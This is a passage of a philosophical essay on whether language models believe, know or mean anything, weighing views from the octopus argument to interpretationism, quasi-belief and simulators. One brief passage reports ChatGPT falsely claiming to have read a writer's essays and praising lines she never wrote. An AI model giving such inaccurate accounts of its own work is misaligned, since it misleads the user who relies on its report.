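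The claim that beliefs are superfluous holds only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from belief and is better. The two do not obviously compete. Bob's neurons explain his answer, yet few people conclude that his beliefs had nothing to do with it. Anyone who draws that conclusion about a network needs to explain why the two cases differ.

The training objective itself also leaves a great deal undecided. In pretraining, a program adjusts the network to reduce the average loss

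L = −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in the text, wᵢ is the token that actually came at position i, and P is the probability that the network gave it in view of the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.80 for "Burundi" adds about 0.22 to the sum, while a probability of 0.15 would add about 1.90. The formula rewards high probabilities for the right tokens, however the network arrives at them. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A network may memorise these answers or work them out, and either will lower the loss.

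A network might predict text more efficiently by working out answers than by storing each one. The United Nations has 54 African member states, which make 1,431 pairs. A network could learn to identify which country in each pair lies further south by storing 1,431 separate answers. It could also store 54 latitudes and compare them, which takes much less room and covers pairs that no text mentions. Training a network to predict text can therefore push it to acquire something like a map.

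There is some evidence that this happens. In an experiment described by Freire and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of space and time inside Llama-2, an earlier family of Meta's models. Freire and colleagues caution that a network does not necessarily use all the information that researchers can read from it. The Othello experiment partly answers this worry, because altering the representation changed what the network did, but a board game is far simpler than a real place such as East Africa. A network could also store latitudes as an atlas does, without knowing them. These findings therefore weaken the argument from training, but they do not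 show that networks have beliefs.

The explanation from training is not clearly better, either. Grzankowski and colleagues object that it fits every possible output and so predicts none in particular. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Suppose a model correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket. If it can work out what other people believe, it should also succeed with new stories of this kind, but if it has only matched a familiar pattern, small changes to the story should cause mistakes. Training on the next token could produce either result, so only further tests can decide between the two hypotheses.

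Grzankowski and colleagues allow one plausible exception. A network trained on people's descriptions of their feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are poor evidence of feeling. The same reasoning applies to an answer's knowledgeable tone, but not to a long run of correct answers to unfamiliar questions, because learning to sound knowledgeable cannot explain them.

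The other form of the argument is that a language model's history rules out understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a model produces text without communicative intent or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent what people want and intend while learning to predict what they write. Training on human ratings makes this more plausible, because the ratings depend on people's preferences. They also doubt that anyone yet knows which histories understanding requires. This is a good reason to leave the question open, but it gives no reason to think that a given model understands its reader.

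### The octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued in 2020 that text alone is the wrong kind of evidence for learning meaning. In their thought experiment, as Freire and colleagues recount it, two stranded people exchange messages while a hyper-intelligent octopus observes the conversation. The octopus learns to predict the replies so well that it eventually impersonates one of them. It can keep up a friendly exchange but fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances it cannot observe.

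Suppose one of the two writes that a storm has taken her roof and asks what she could build from the driftwood beside her. The octopus has learned which words tend to appear with "driftwood", but has never seen any wood or built anything. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language does not give access to meaning, which they understand as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. *Language writ large* describes what is missing as sensorimotor grounding, the capacity to connect words to the things they refer to.

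The octopus story is a weak prediction of how language models will behave. The octopus has followed only one conversation, while a language model has trained on trillions of tokens, which may well include carpentry manuals and accounts of shipwrecks. The model might therefore give excellent advice about driftwood. Where a model fails depends on what its training text covered and how well it generalises, and the story gives no evidence about either.

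Bender and Koller could grant that the octopus gave excellent advice and still deny that it understood the words. Their claim about meaning depends on a particular theory of meaning, as Freire and colleagues point out. On rival theories, a word's meaning lies at least partly in its relations to other words or in the inferences it supports. For instance, someone who classifies a thing as a dog can infer that it is an animal. A system could learn many of these relations from text. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory based on inference fits language models, because they think the theory relies on representations of the world that exist before language.

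People also know about things they have never encountered. Alice may never have been to Rwanda or Burundi, and may have learned everything she knows about them from books. But she has walked south, crossed borders and compared maps with the ground, so her words for distant places are connected to words for things she has dealt with. A model trained only on text has no such experience to start from. People disagree about whether knowing a fact of geography requires it, and the octopus example illustrates that disagreement but cannot resolve it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* counts it as an error to treat next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a system has no access to meaning. It describes the belief that language models think like humans as the opposite error.

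### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul looked for a position between saying that language models know things and saying that they know nothing. They grant the models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities with language and with tasks. They suggest it may be a new kind of knowledge, and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. BOT has instrumental knowledge of East Africa if it can reliably answer questions, write summaries and complete other tasks about the region.

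The two kinds of knowledge may overlap. Yildirim and Paul ask how far instrumental knowledge includes world models, which are structured internal representations of how things are and how they work. They suggest that a network may make a trade-off, because a world model is demanding to use and many tasks come up so often that a less demanding method will do. A network could have a stock answer about Rwanda's southern neighbour and need something like a map only for unusual questions, such as which borders a traveller would cross on an indirect route. If so, the question "does it know African geography?" has no single answer, because the network might have an internal map of one region and only a set of phrases for another.

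Goddu and colleagues replied that language models do not know anything. As Freire and colleagues summarise the position, current models have no beliefs or understanding because they generate language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. Goddu and colleagues call attributing humanlike knowledge to models, even in a limited way, "misguided and downright dangerous" because it misleads people about what the technology can't do.

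This conflates two objections that need different evidence. The claim that models lack a grasp of truth is about the models, and it depends on the same arguments about grounding and contact with the world found in Shanahan and the octopus thought experiment. The claim about danger is about readers. It could be correct even if some models did know things, because people who hear that a model "knows" medicine may assume that it also has a doctor's judgment. That risk is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it cannot show that the model doesn't know medicine. "Instrumental knowledge" is safe as a technical term for a set of abilities, but it has a more basic problem, which is that people tend to drop the adjective. A claim about what a model can do then easily becomes a claim about what it believes.

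### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Shanahan in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If BOT's sentence about Burundi has no meaning, it is neither true nor false and cannot express knowledge.

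Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners naturally take her words in a sense that makes them true. So her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, arguing that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages and that a speaker has to pick out the conventions of one of them. Speakers don't need to do this consciously. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and it is enough that one of them led her to speak.

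In their view, nothing in a language model does this job. Its tokens are often not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical identifier in both senses. The same type of network can process images, brain scans or protein data, and nothing in its vectors indicates which. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places and remembers a subway line. The network has only learned which tokens tend to go together.

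Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning as a pretence in which readers treat a chatbot's text as though a competent speaker had written it. A passer-by might do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that looked like a sentence about a bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that it is useful. If Alice asks whether any mammals can fly and the screen shows that a bat can, she will take "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes the sentence relevant, and she may learn something true.

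Their point about "bat" holds only for the start of the computation. The identifier and the first vector are the same in both senses, but later layers adapt the vector to its context. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain how training produces this result for "racket". Training pushes the word's vector in one direction when words such as "tennis" and "serve" appear nearby, and in another direction when words such as "din" and "banging" do. Later predictions depend on the difference. A network therefore has something that separates the two senses, as Sita's concepts do, although this alone does not show that either vector is *about* rackets.

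Stone and Stojnić also deny that meaning requires matching intentions, for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says by mistake, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to say anything about rats. In another of their cases, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. A nurse who then carries out a test can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

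According to Stone and Stojnić, whether an utterance is a use of the word "rats" depends on the process that selected it. Speakers have a mental store of words, each linked through earlier speakers to the occasion on which someone coined it, and a speaker who says "rats" by mistake has activated the wrong word. A network learns its words from text that people wrote, so its words have such links too, unlike the marks left by a wave or an ant. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output we can treat as real chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

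They add that critics of chatbots, like enthusiasts, have to assume that the output means something, because a statement must have a meaning to be false. For example, in 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included claims that it had read every word and praise for lines she had never written.

The slips show that people can say things they did not intend, but the contestant and the doctor are both English speakers with many other intentions, so their slips do not show that a system without any intentions can say things. That conclusion has to rest on the chess comparison and the history of the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopied book has meaning although a photocopier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what the author wrote. They deny that training preserves meaning in this way.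 If a community's language had English grammar but wildly different meanings, and its texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a network trained on those texts would learn the same parameters. They argue that meaning therefore makes no difference to the network.

This test seems to me to measure the wrong thing, because the statistics of a text depend on what its words mean. If "Burundi" were our name for Norway, few people would write that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The test changes the meanings but holds the statistics fixed, which rules out the way meaning affects training. By the same test, a mercury thermometer would not respond to temperature, because its reading would stay the same if the room grew warmer and the mercury somehow did not expand. Stone and Stojnić, who argue that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful, therefore have the better case.

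But even if a chatbot's words have meaning, very little follows about whether it knows anything. Stone and Stojnić do not assume that chatbots have minds, and they set aside whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, itself *means* that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence. An atlas also contains meaningful, true sentences. If BOT's words mean what they seem to mean, Alice has read a true statement about Burundi, but it remains open whether BOT believes it.

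### Search, code and pictures

Shanahan wrote about a simple question-answering system in 2022 and early 2023. Many assistants now search the web, run programs and take in images, so the claim that they have no contact with anything outside their training text needs to be reexamined.

Suppose Alice asks whether a border crossing between Rwanda and Burundi is open today. The system runs a search, finds an official notice that the crossing has closed, and reports the closure. If the notice had announced that the crossing was open, the system would have answered differently. Running code provides a more direct check. A system may write a program to sort a list, run it, find that the result is wrong, and correct the program. Whether the program works doesn't depend on what people usually write. In both cases the system changes its answer in response to evidence, which is close to what Shanahan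 said BOT could not do.

The bare model is in much the same position as before, since search results and error messages reach it as more tokens, just as Alice's question does. Shanahan anticipated this. He allowed that treating a system as a believer becomes more compelling when it regularly consults outside sources, but only for the system as a whole. He also insisted that something more happens when Alice checks Wikipedia, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world and a way of life with other people. Alice is such an animal, but this objection is weaker than his original one, that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in the light of evidence. That requirement is fairly specific, and a system can meet it to varying degrees. Pointing out that a system is generally unlike a human being doesn't show what else it would need in order to know something.

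Images raise a different difficulty. Shanahan worried that a model might label a photograph "dog" because it contains a kennel, since the two often appear together. The label would then match the picture, but a dog would not have caused it. People make similar mistakes, but they can look inside the kennel. The important question is therefore whether the system can check its first impression, for instance by asking for another photograph. Shanahan imagined a system that forms hypotheses about an image, tests them, perhaps with a person's help, and trains its language model not to repeat the false ones. He thought it would be less problematic to say that such a system has beliefs.

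He was more cautious about a robot called SayCan. Its language model rated how useful an action, such as finding a sponge, would be for carrying out an instruction, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge whether the action was possible. The robot then attempted the action with the best combined rating. The robot's words had some connection to sponges, but the language model had learned them from text alone, and the robot used language only to receive instructions and describe its actions. People learn to talk through activities they share with others, and having a body does not by itself provide that.

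A correction from a search or a failed program may also be short-lived, because it normally changes the record of the conversation and leaves the network's parameters as they were. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists persistent online learning and a stable internal state among the things that current models lack. This matters if Alice wants to know what BOT will get right next week, but it matters less to whether BOT knows something now. A man who cannot form new memories still knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda while he is looking at a map.

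Stone and Stojnić think that retrieved documents and intermediate reasoning do nothing to give chatbots communicative intentions. These additions may constrain what a model outputs, but they do not improve its ability to recognise what a user needs to know. This supports Shanahan's contrast between BOT and Bob, who answers with Alice in mind. But the point concerns telling rather than knowing, since a person can know where Burundi is without wanting to inform anyone.

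Tools also help only when the system uses them. According to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT generated praise for Guinzburg's essays without having retrieved them, and its later output, which stated that it had failed to open some of them, still falsely implied that it had read others. An answer produced this way has no more contact with the essays than BOT had with Burundi.

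## The view that acting reliably as a knower is enough

Deflationists think that knowing takes more than giving good answers, such as contact with the world or an intention to inform. Other philosophers think the right behaviour is enough. Alice has only Bob's behaviour to go on, and she credits him with knowing East Africa because he answers questions about it, plans sensible routes through it and objects when someone puts Kenya in the wrong place. If a machine did all this as dependably as Bob, some of these philosophers would say that it had beliefs about East Africa, because they think having beliefs consists in behaving this way. Others would say only that we had good evidence of its beliefs, which could still be misleading.

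### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the *physical stance* would calculate what its circuits will do from the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the *design stance* would work through its program. Someone taking the *intentional stance*, as an opponent at the board does, assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and expects it to make the best move it can find. In general, to take the intentional stance is to work out what a thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

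Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He thought that the person making the predictions picks out a real pattern in the behaviour and does not invent the beliefs. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee exactly how his fingers move as he dials to order some shares, but in Dennett's view they would miss the pattern, because they would not see that he could have placed the same order in other words with the same effect on the market.

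Language models seem well suited to this treatment. Nobody can predict a network's answer by working through 405 billion parameters by hand. But if we suppose that BOT believes Burundi is south of Rwanda and that it wants to answer correctly, we can predict its replies to many related questions, such as which country a driver heading south from Kigali will enter next.

Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into a theory of what beliefs are. On the version in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. Interpretationists have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts much alone. The answer "Burundi" could come from a system that believes Burundi is to the south and wants to inform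 Alice, or from one that believes it is to the north and wants to mislead her. Further questions would rule out many such pairings, but a thorough liar with thoroughly false beliefs could still give the same true answers as an honest expert. Interpretationists therefore add a principle of charity, on which we should prefer the interpretation that makes a system mostly right and its actions reasonable.

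This makes the theory more demanding than it first appears. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. They argue that the model meets important conditions for having representations, but a crucial question about action is whether its outputs are stable enough to be explained as promoting goals. If every small change in wording made a different goal fit, ascribing goals to the model would help us predict very little. Researchers can test this by ascribing beliefs to a model and checking whether those beliefs predict what it does next.

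Lederman and Mahowald offer a different reason to take the theory seriously. They begin by defending the idea that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people wrote. Even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human text it draws on. New names for new things are harder for this idea to explain. Suppose Alice gives an assistant a table of villages, and it picks out seven that share a water source, calls them "the Ridge group" and uses the name correctly from then on. Nobody had used that name for those villages before, so the assistant cannot have inherited the reference from an earlier writer. If the assistant has beliefs and intentions, a simple explanation is that it meant those seven villages. The case is suggestive, but a deflationist could reply that the name refers to them only because Alice accepts it.

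Many people will still find it odd to say that a chatbot *wants* to inform anyone. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and think our hearer may have the answer. In the abstract, he says that treating language models as having beliefs and desires gives us considerable predictive power, but finds it implausible that they desire to communicate. An interpretationist can remove the contradiction by answering that "wants" means only that the system's behaviour dependably promotes a goal, but a reader who thought that wanting involved caring will feel that the interpretationist has changed the subject.

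### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions rather than with success in prediction. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to say so when asked, goes to the fridge when making tea, and feels surprised to find none. No item on this list is essential, and a person can fit the pattern more or less closely. A man who sincerely says a bridge is safe, but always takes a detour to avoid it, only partly fits the pattern for believing it is safe. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described everything this man is inclined to say, do, think and feel, there need be no hidden fact about what he "really" believes.

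This account suits chatbots because it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer about whether they believe something. BOT may have many of the dispositions that go with believing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. It says so in several languages, uses the fact to plan a journey and corrects a user who denies it. But those dispositions also include tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at a map that shows Burundi to the north. Schwitzgebel thinks that if behaviour is what matters, robots and language models may soon have beliefs or may have them already. If consciousness is also essential to belief, it is much harder to tell whether they do.

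It is hard to decide which human dispositions are part of belief and which merely accompany it in people, a difficulty Grzankowski and colleagues call the "specificity problem". People usually feel some discomfort when they meet evidence against what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that feels nothing has no beliefs, however well it answers. If belief requires only simple assertions or choices that suit the context, even chess computers have beliefs. Alice can't settle which dispositions belief requires by listing BOT's, but she can use the list to predict what BOT will do, whatever she decides about belief.

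### From correct answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the most ambitious view in this debate. They argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans, though they deliberately leave out consciousness. They start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and infer the rest from links between mental states. On their account, if something reliably gives correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it knows something about that subject, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.

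Cappelen and Dever's inference from correct answers to knowledge is much better than the inference from fluent talk to knowledge. It requires correct answers to varied questions, so the invented birthplace of an obscure botanist does not support it. To defend it, they imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They ask how Adam finds out what anyone knows. We usually judge by people's answers, as when teachers set tests, or when we return to a friend for film recommendations because she answered our last question about French cinema. They argue that if Claude's correct answers do not come from knowledge, its continued success looks like a fluke.

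But Adam has another explanation, that the network stores information about Spain and can retrieve it. An atlas is also consistently right, and nobody thinks this is luck. Cappelen and Dever could reply that an atlas can't be used to answer a variety of questions in conversation, or work out one fact from another. That is true, and the dispute is then about how flexibly a system must use its information before we call the information a belief. Their argument doesn't settle that question, although it gives Adam some reason to say what more he requires.

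They also defend the starting observation. They argue that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would be right well over 99% of the time. We don't confuse people with refrigerators, for example. On their view, we have a great deal of evidence that language models say and believe things, because a great many people judge that they do.

We can learn little about chatbots from the figure of 99%. Suppose someone judges whether things have minds only by checking whether they can hold a conversation. This method would score 100% on a test of 1,000 talkative adults and 1,000 refrigerators, but the test would not include a machine that talks without a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry and reply that we don't judge by outward form, since we readily ascribe thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. But our willingness to ascribe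 minds to unfamiliar things doesn't show that we would be right to do so.

### Accepting belief but not consciousness

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more limited position, which they call modest inflationism. They think it is reasonable by default to ascribe a mind to something that converses coherently and seems to have a view of the world, and they then ask whether there are good reasons to withdraw the ascription. The default is strongest for states that can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding" terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. They are much more cautious about consciousness, because many theorists think it requires a high degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness. They also count moral agency and imaginative creativity among the more demanding capacities.

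Grzankowski and colleagues defend the default partly on the grounds that everyday usage helps to fix what our words refer to. Botanists learned that kelp is not a plant, but they still looked for a category that included most of what people call plants. Similarly, if people widely apply "belief" to language models, a scientific account of belief should try to accommodate that usage and explain any large departure from it. This is a reason to give usage some weight, though perhaps less than Grzankowski and colleagues suppose. People had centuries to settle how to use "plant", while a video of less than five minutes can change how much of a mind they ascribe to a chatbot.

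Grzankowski and colleagues take their example of an undemanding account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this account, someone believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda if they have an internal state that represents this and plays the usual causal role of a belief, such as combining with desires to produce action. Human belief may involve more than this, so Grzankowski and colleagues call a state that meets Fodor's conditions an "F-belief". They anticipate the objection that this makes their claim trivial, since anyone can define a word so that language models satisfy it. They reply that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary and pick out a real kind of mental state, of which human belief may be a richer form.

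F-belief requires an internal representation with the right effects, and a system can behave well without one. Reliable performance is therefore not enough to make modest inflationism true, though it is enough to justify ascribing beliefs by default. Grzankowski and colleagues say their view is compatible with interpretationism but does not depend on it. This is an advantage, because they can accept that discoveries about a network's internal workings might count against ascribing a particular belief. A strict interpretationist would have to say that such discoveries matter only if they change what we should expect the system to do.

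### Knowing without access to one's reasons

Even if BOT correctly believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it might be right by luck. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. In Sosa's terms, someone has *animal knowledge* when their belief is true because of their competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a well-founded view of that competence. A dog can have animal knowledge of where its bowl is without any opinion about its own memory.

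On a reliabilist view, a language model could have animal knowledge of geography without access to its reasons. Training has given the network a reliable ability to answer questions about borders correctly, and "Burundi" is correct because of that ability. Hila accepts that models are reliable in this way but denies that this gives them knowledge. Hila and the reliabilist agree about what BOT does and disagree only about whether reliably giving true answers is enough for knowledge, a question philosophers have long disputed about people.

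Laurence BonJour's example of Norman is a good test of the reliabilist position. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought that this belief was irrational from Norman's own point of view, and that Norman did not know where the president was. Many people agree, and anyone who does should hesitate to say that BOT knows things merely because its answers are reliable.

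Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT is better off than this because it can give reasons. When asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it cites the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the later groups it inspired. But a system can state good reasons that had no part in producing its answer, as Cappelen and Dever accept when they discuss mathematical reasoning. The reasons ChatGPT gives are therefore some evidence that it has reflective knowledge, but they don't establish that it does.

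For simple facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, they suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way may itself be evidence for the model. They compare it to a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, which also comes from long exposure to language and which most speakers can't explain. They find it too simple to say that ChatGPT knows such facts because it was told them in its training text, since a network that does not yet understand English cannot be told anything in English.

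The comparison is reasonable only where the inclination reliably matches the truth. A speaker's sense of grammar is dependable because the speech community largely determines what is grammatical, but the community doesn't determine where a botanist was born. If the network gives no birth year a probability above 3%, it also has no settled inclination to say 1834, although the program may print that year. Cappelen and Dever could therefore say that the network has no belief about the date, which seems right, but they would have to look beyond the printed answer.

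Reliabilists also have to decide *which* process must be reliable. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of questions about national borders and 20% of questions about obscure botanists. If it answers 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second, it gets 882 + 20 = 902 right, or about 90%. The process that produced "Burundi" is 98% reliable if we count only border questions, and 90% reliable if we count every question. For an answer about a botanist, the same choice is between 20% and 90%. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too. It matters in practice with chatbots because Alice sees the same tone in every answer, and can easily assume that an answer about a botanist's birthplace is as reliable as the model's answers overall.

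### Three meanings of "acts as if it knows"

People often try to avoid the dispute by saying that a chatbot acts "as if" it knew things. The phrase can mean three different things.

An impostor in a hospital acts as if he knows medicine by pretending to know it. If a chatbot itself pretends in this way, there must be something that does the pretending. Cappelen and Dever object that this ascribes more psychology to the chatbot, not less. To pretend to answer a question, Claude would need a plan to play the part of someone who answers it and a belief about what that person would say. The objection works against anyone who takes the pretence literally, but those who describe chatbots as playing roles may mean something weaker.

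Sailors who steer by the stars may treat the sky as a sphere turning around the Earth. This is a *convenient fiction of the observer*, in which only the sailors are pretending. Shanahan has something like this in mind when he compares "BOT knew" to saying that a phone thinks we are in the car park. The philosopher Mallory goes further and treats the whole conversation as make-believe, in which a chatbot's text is a prop, like a flat rock that children use as the table at a tea party.

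Cappelen and Dever reply that people who speak loosely usually retreat when challenged. Someone who says dinner will be ready in an hour will admit it may take a little longer, but someone who says Claude answered a question will insist that it really did. We also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered, using the same verb for each. Cappelen and Dever add that children at play can decide that a broken stick is still a sword, whereas nobody decides that Claude's sentence about Madrid is a question about Hitchcock films.

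The retraction test shows less than Cappelen and Dever need. People may stand by "answered" and still retract "knows" or "believes". For example, someone could insist that a pocket calculator really gave the right answer without thinking that it believed anything. Make-believe can also have fixed rules, since readers of a novel are not free to decide where the detective lives. Cappelen and Dever do show that many users are not aware of using a fiction, so the make-believe account describes those users' thinking poorly, though it could still be good advice about what they ought to think.

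A doctor waiting for test results may treat a patient as if he had an infection without having a view on whether he has one. David Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" to describe systems in a similar way, leaving open whether they have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and notes that most philosophers do not think such behaviour is enough for belief. In the abstract for a May 2026 lecture, published by Bay Area Science as *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

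The term "quasi-belief" is useful when it makes no difference whether a model really believes something. A programmer may need to know whether an assistant takes itself to be writing code for Windows or Linux, because this affects which commands it will use. She can find out what it quasi-believes without deciding whether it has real beliefs. The danger is that people will start using the term to deny real belief, when it was meant to leave that question open. "BOT has a quasi-belief" does not mean that BOT has *only* a quasi-belief, which is a further claim that needs an argument.

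Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether a model has a belief or just a quasi-belief. He thinks we must eventually answer that question and that the term brings us no closer to doing so. Chalmers himself sets a low bar for quasi-beliefs and grants them to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment. Congdon adds that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once by telling it to play a villain, so the term may describe little more than a prediction tied to one context.

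Congdon's first objection is correct about whether BOT knows where Burundi is. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, so a true and reliably produced quasi-belief is at most quasi-knowledge. But Chalmers never claimed to settle that question. The point about the villain is weaker, because a villain's words may not express what the rest of the system would otherwise treat as true. An actor can deny on stage that the Earth is round and still believe that it is. Chalmers only needs a model to be consistent enough across situations for us to predict something from the quasi-beliefs we ascribe to it. Where a model isn't that consistent, he can say that it has no quasi-belief on that subject.

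### A thermostat, ELIZA and a lookup table

If behaviour is enough for belief, we need to know which behaviour. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. We could say that it believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it, and we would predict its behaviour correctly. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case, with a handful of very simple beliefs. He thought that adding more sensors and more ways to act leads gradually to systems with rich beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald likewise emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, unlike views on which belief requires consciousness or intelligence.

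Interpretationists who dislike this result can ask whether we learn anything new by ascribing beliefs. Dennett imagined someone who claimed that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The story doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat helps almost as little, since we can predict it equally well from the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees". A language model is different, because no rule that short predicts its answers about African borders. The drawback of Dennett's own answer is that Alice no longer learns much from "BOT has beliefs". She needs to know how many beliefs it has, how they connect and what they allow her to predict.

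ELIZA fails more clearly. If we ascribe to the therapist program the belief that a patient's boyfriend is causing her trouble, we would expect it to notice when she says that he moved away years ago, and to ask something different. It will do this only if her words happen to contain the right keywords. Someone who knows the script can predict its replies far better than someone who ascribes beliefs to it. Congdon points out that we might still say ELIZA "quasi-desires" to know more about its user, but this helps us predict little except that it will keep asking questions.

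Cappelen and Dever discount people's first impressions of ELIZA because those impressions soon faded, and they trust only judgments that have had time to form. In the case they find most persuasive, a vice-president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. Millions of people have now talked to language models for far longer. But more time improves a judgment only if the machine's replies reveal its limits, so a judgment formed over time is better evidence against ELIZA than for a program designed to keep a conversation going.

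Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table, is a harder case for interpretationists because it behaves exactly like an intelligent speaker in every conversation on its list. Some philosophers accept that it would have a mind. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system whose inputs and outputs are organised like those of a human brain could sustain a conscious, intelligent mind whatever its internal structure. An interpretationist who finds this hard to believe can reply that the programmers' beliefs explain the machine's answers better than any beliefs of its own do. That reply fails if the table came about by chance, and the interpretationist would then have to grant the machine beliefs or accept that how a system produces its answers also matters.

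Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem because they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. In the same way, they argue, the possibility of a machine that talks without thinking does not weaken the evidence that ChatGPT thinks. A sceptic would have to identify a feature that the lookup table lacks, show that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that language models lack it too.

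This demand is fair, but making it means giving up the claim that there is nothing further to find. Detectives who suspect Jones still test the knife for blood. Cappelen and Dever doubt that studying a network's internal workings can reveal its mental states, yet on their account such study could provide the evidence the sceptic needs. If researchers found that BOT's answers about Burundi came from a stock phrase that no other part of the network could use, Alice would have less reason to think BOT believed them, even if every answer so far had been correct.

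## The view that the speaker is a character

We need to know who is speaking under BOT's name before we can decide whether BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Some researchers say the speaker is a character, much like Hamlet. A play can contain a brilliant doctor even if neither the playwright nor the actor could treat a patient. Similarly, Alice may be right that the speaker on her screen seems well informed, and still not know whether anything outside the text has that knowledge.

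### Simulators and role-play

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer using the name janus published an essay called *Simulators*. It argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was a simulator, which continues a text as such a text would be likely to go on, and so produces whatever speakers the text calls for. Earlier writers had expected advanced AI to be an agent with a goal of its own, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, and janus argued that GPT was none of these. Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which determine how a chess player's hand moves but are not themselves playing chess.

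Janus describes a user who got a foolish answer from a model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. The network's parameters were the same both times. Janus's explanation is that a foolish answer was a likely continuation of the first prompt, while the second prompt began a text about a clever speaker. This is only an anecdote, but the explanation is plausible because a network trained on human writing must reproduce mistakes where people are likely to make them if it is to predict that writing well.

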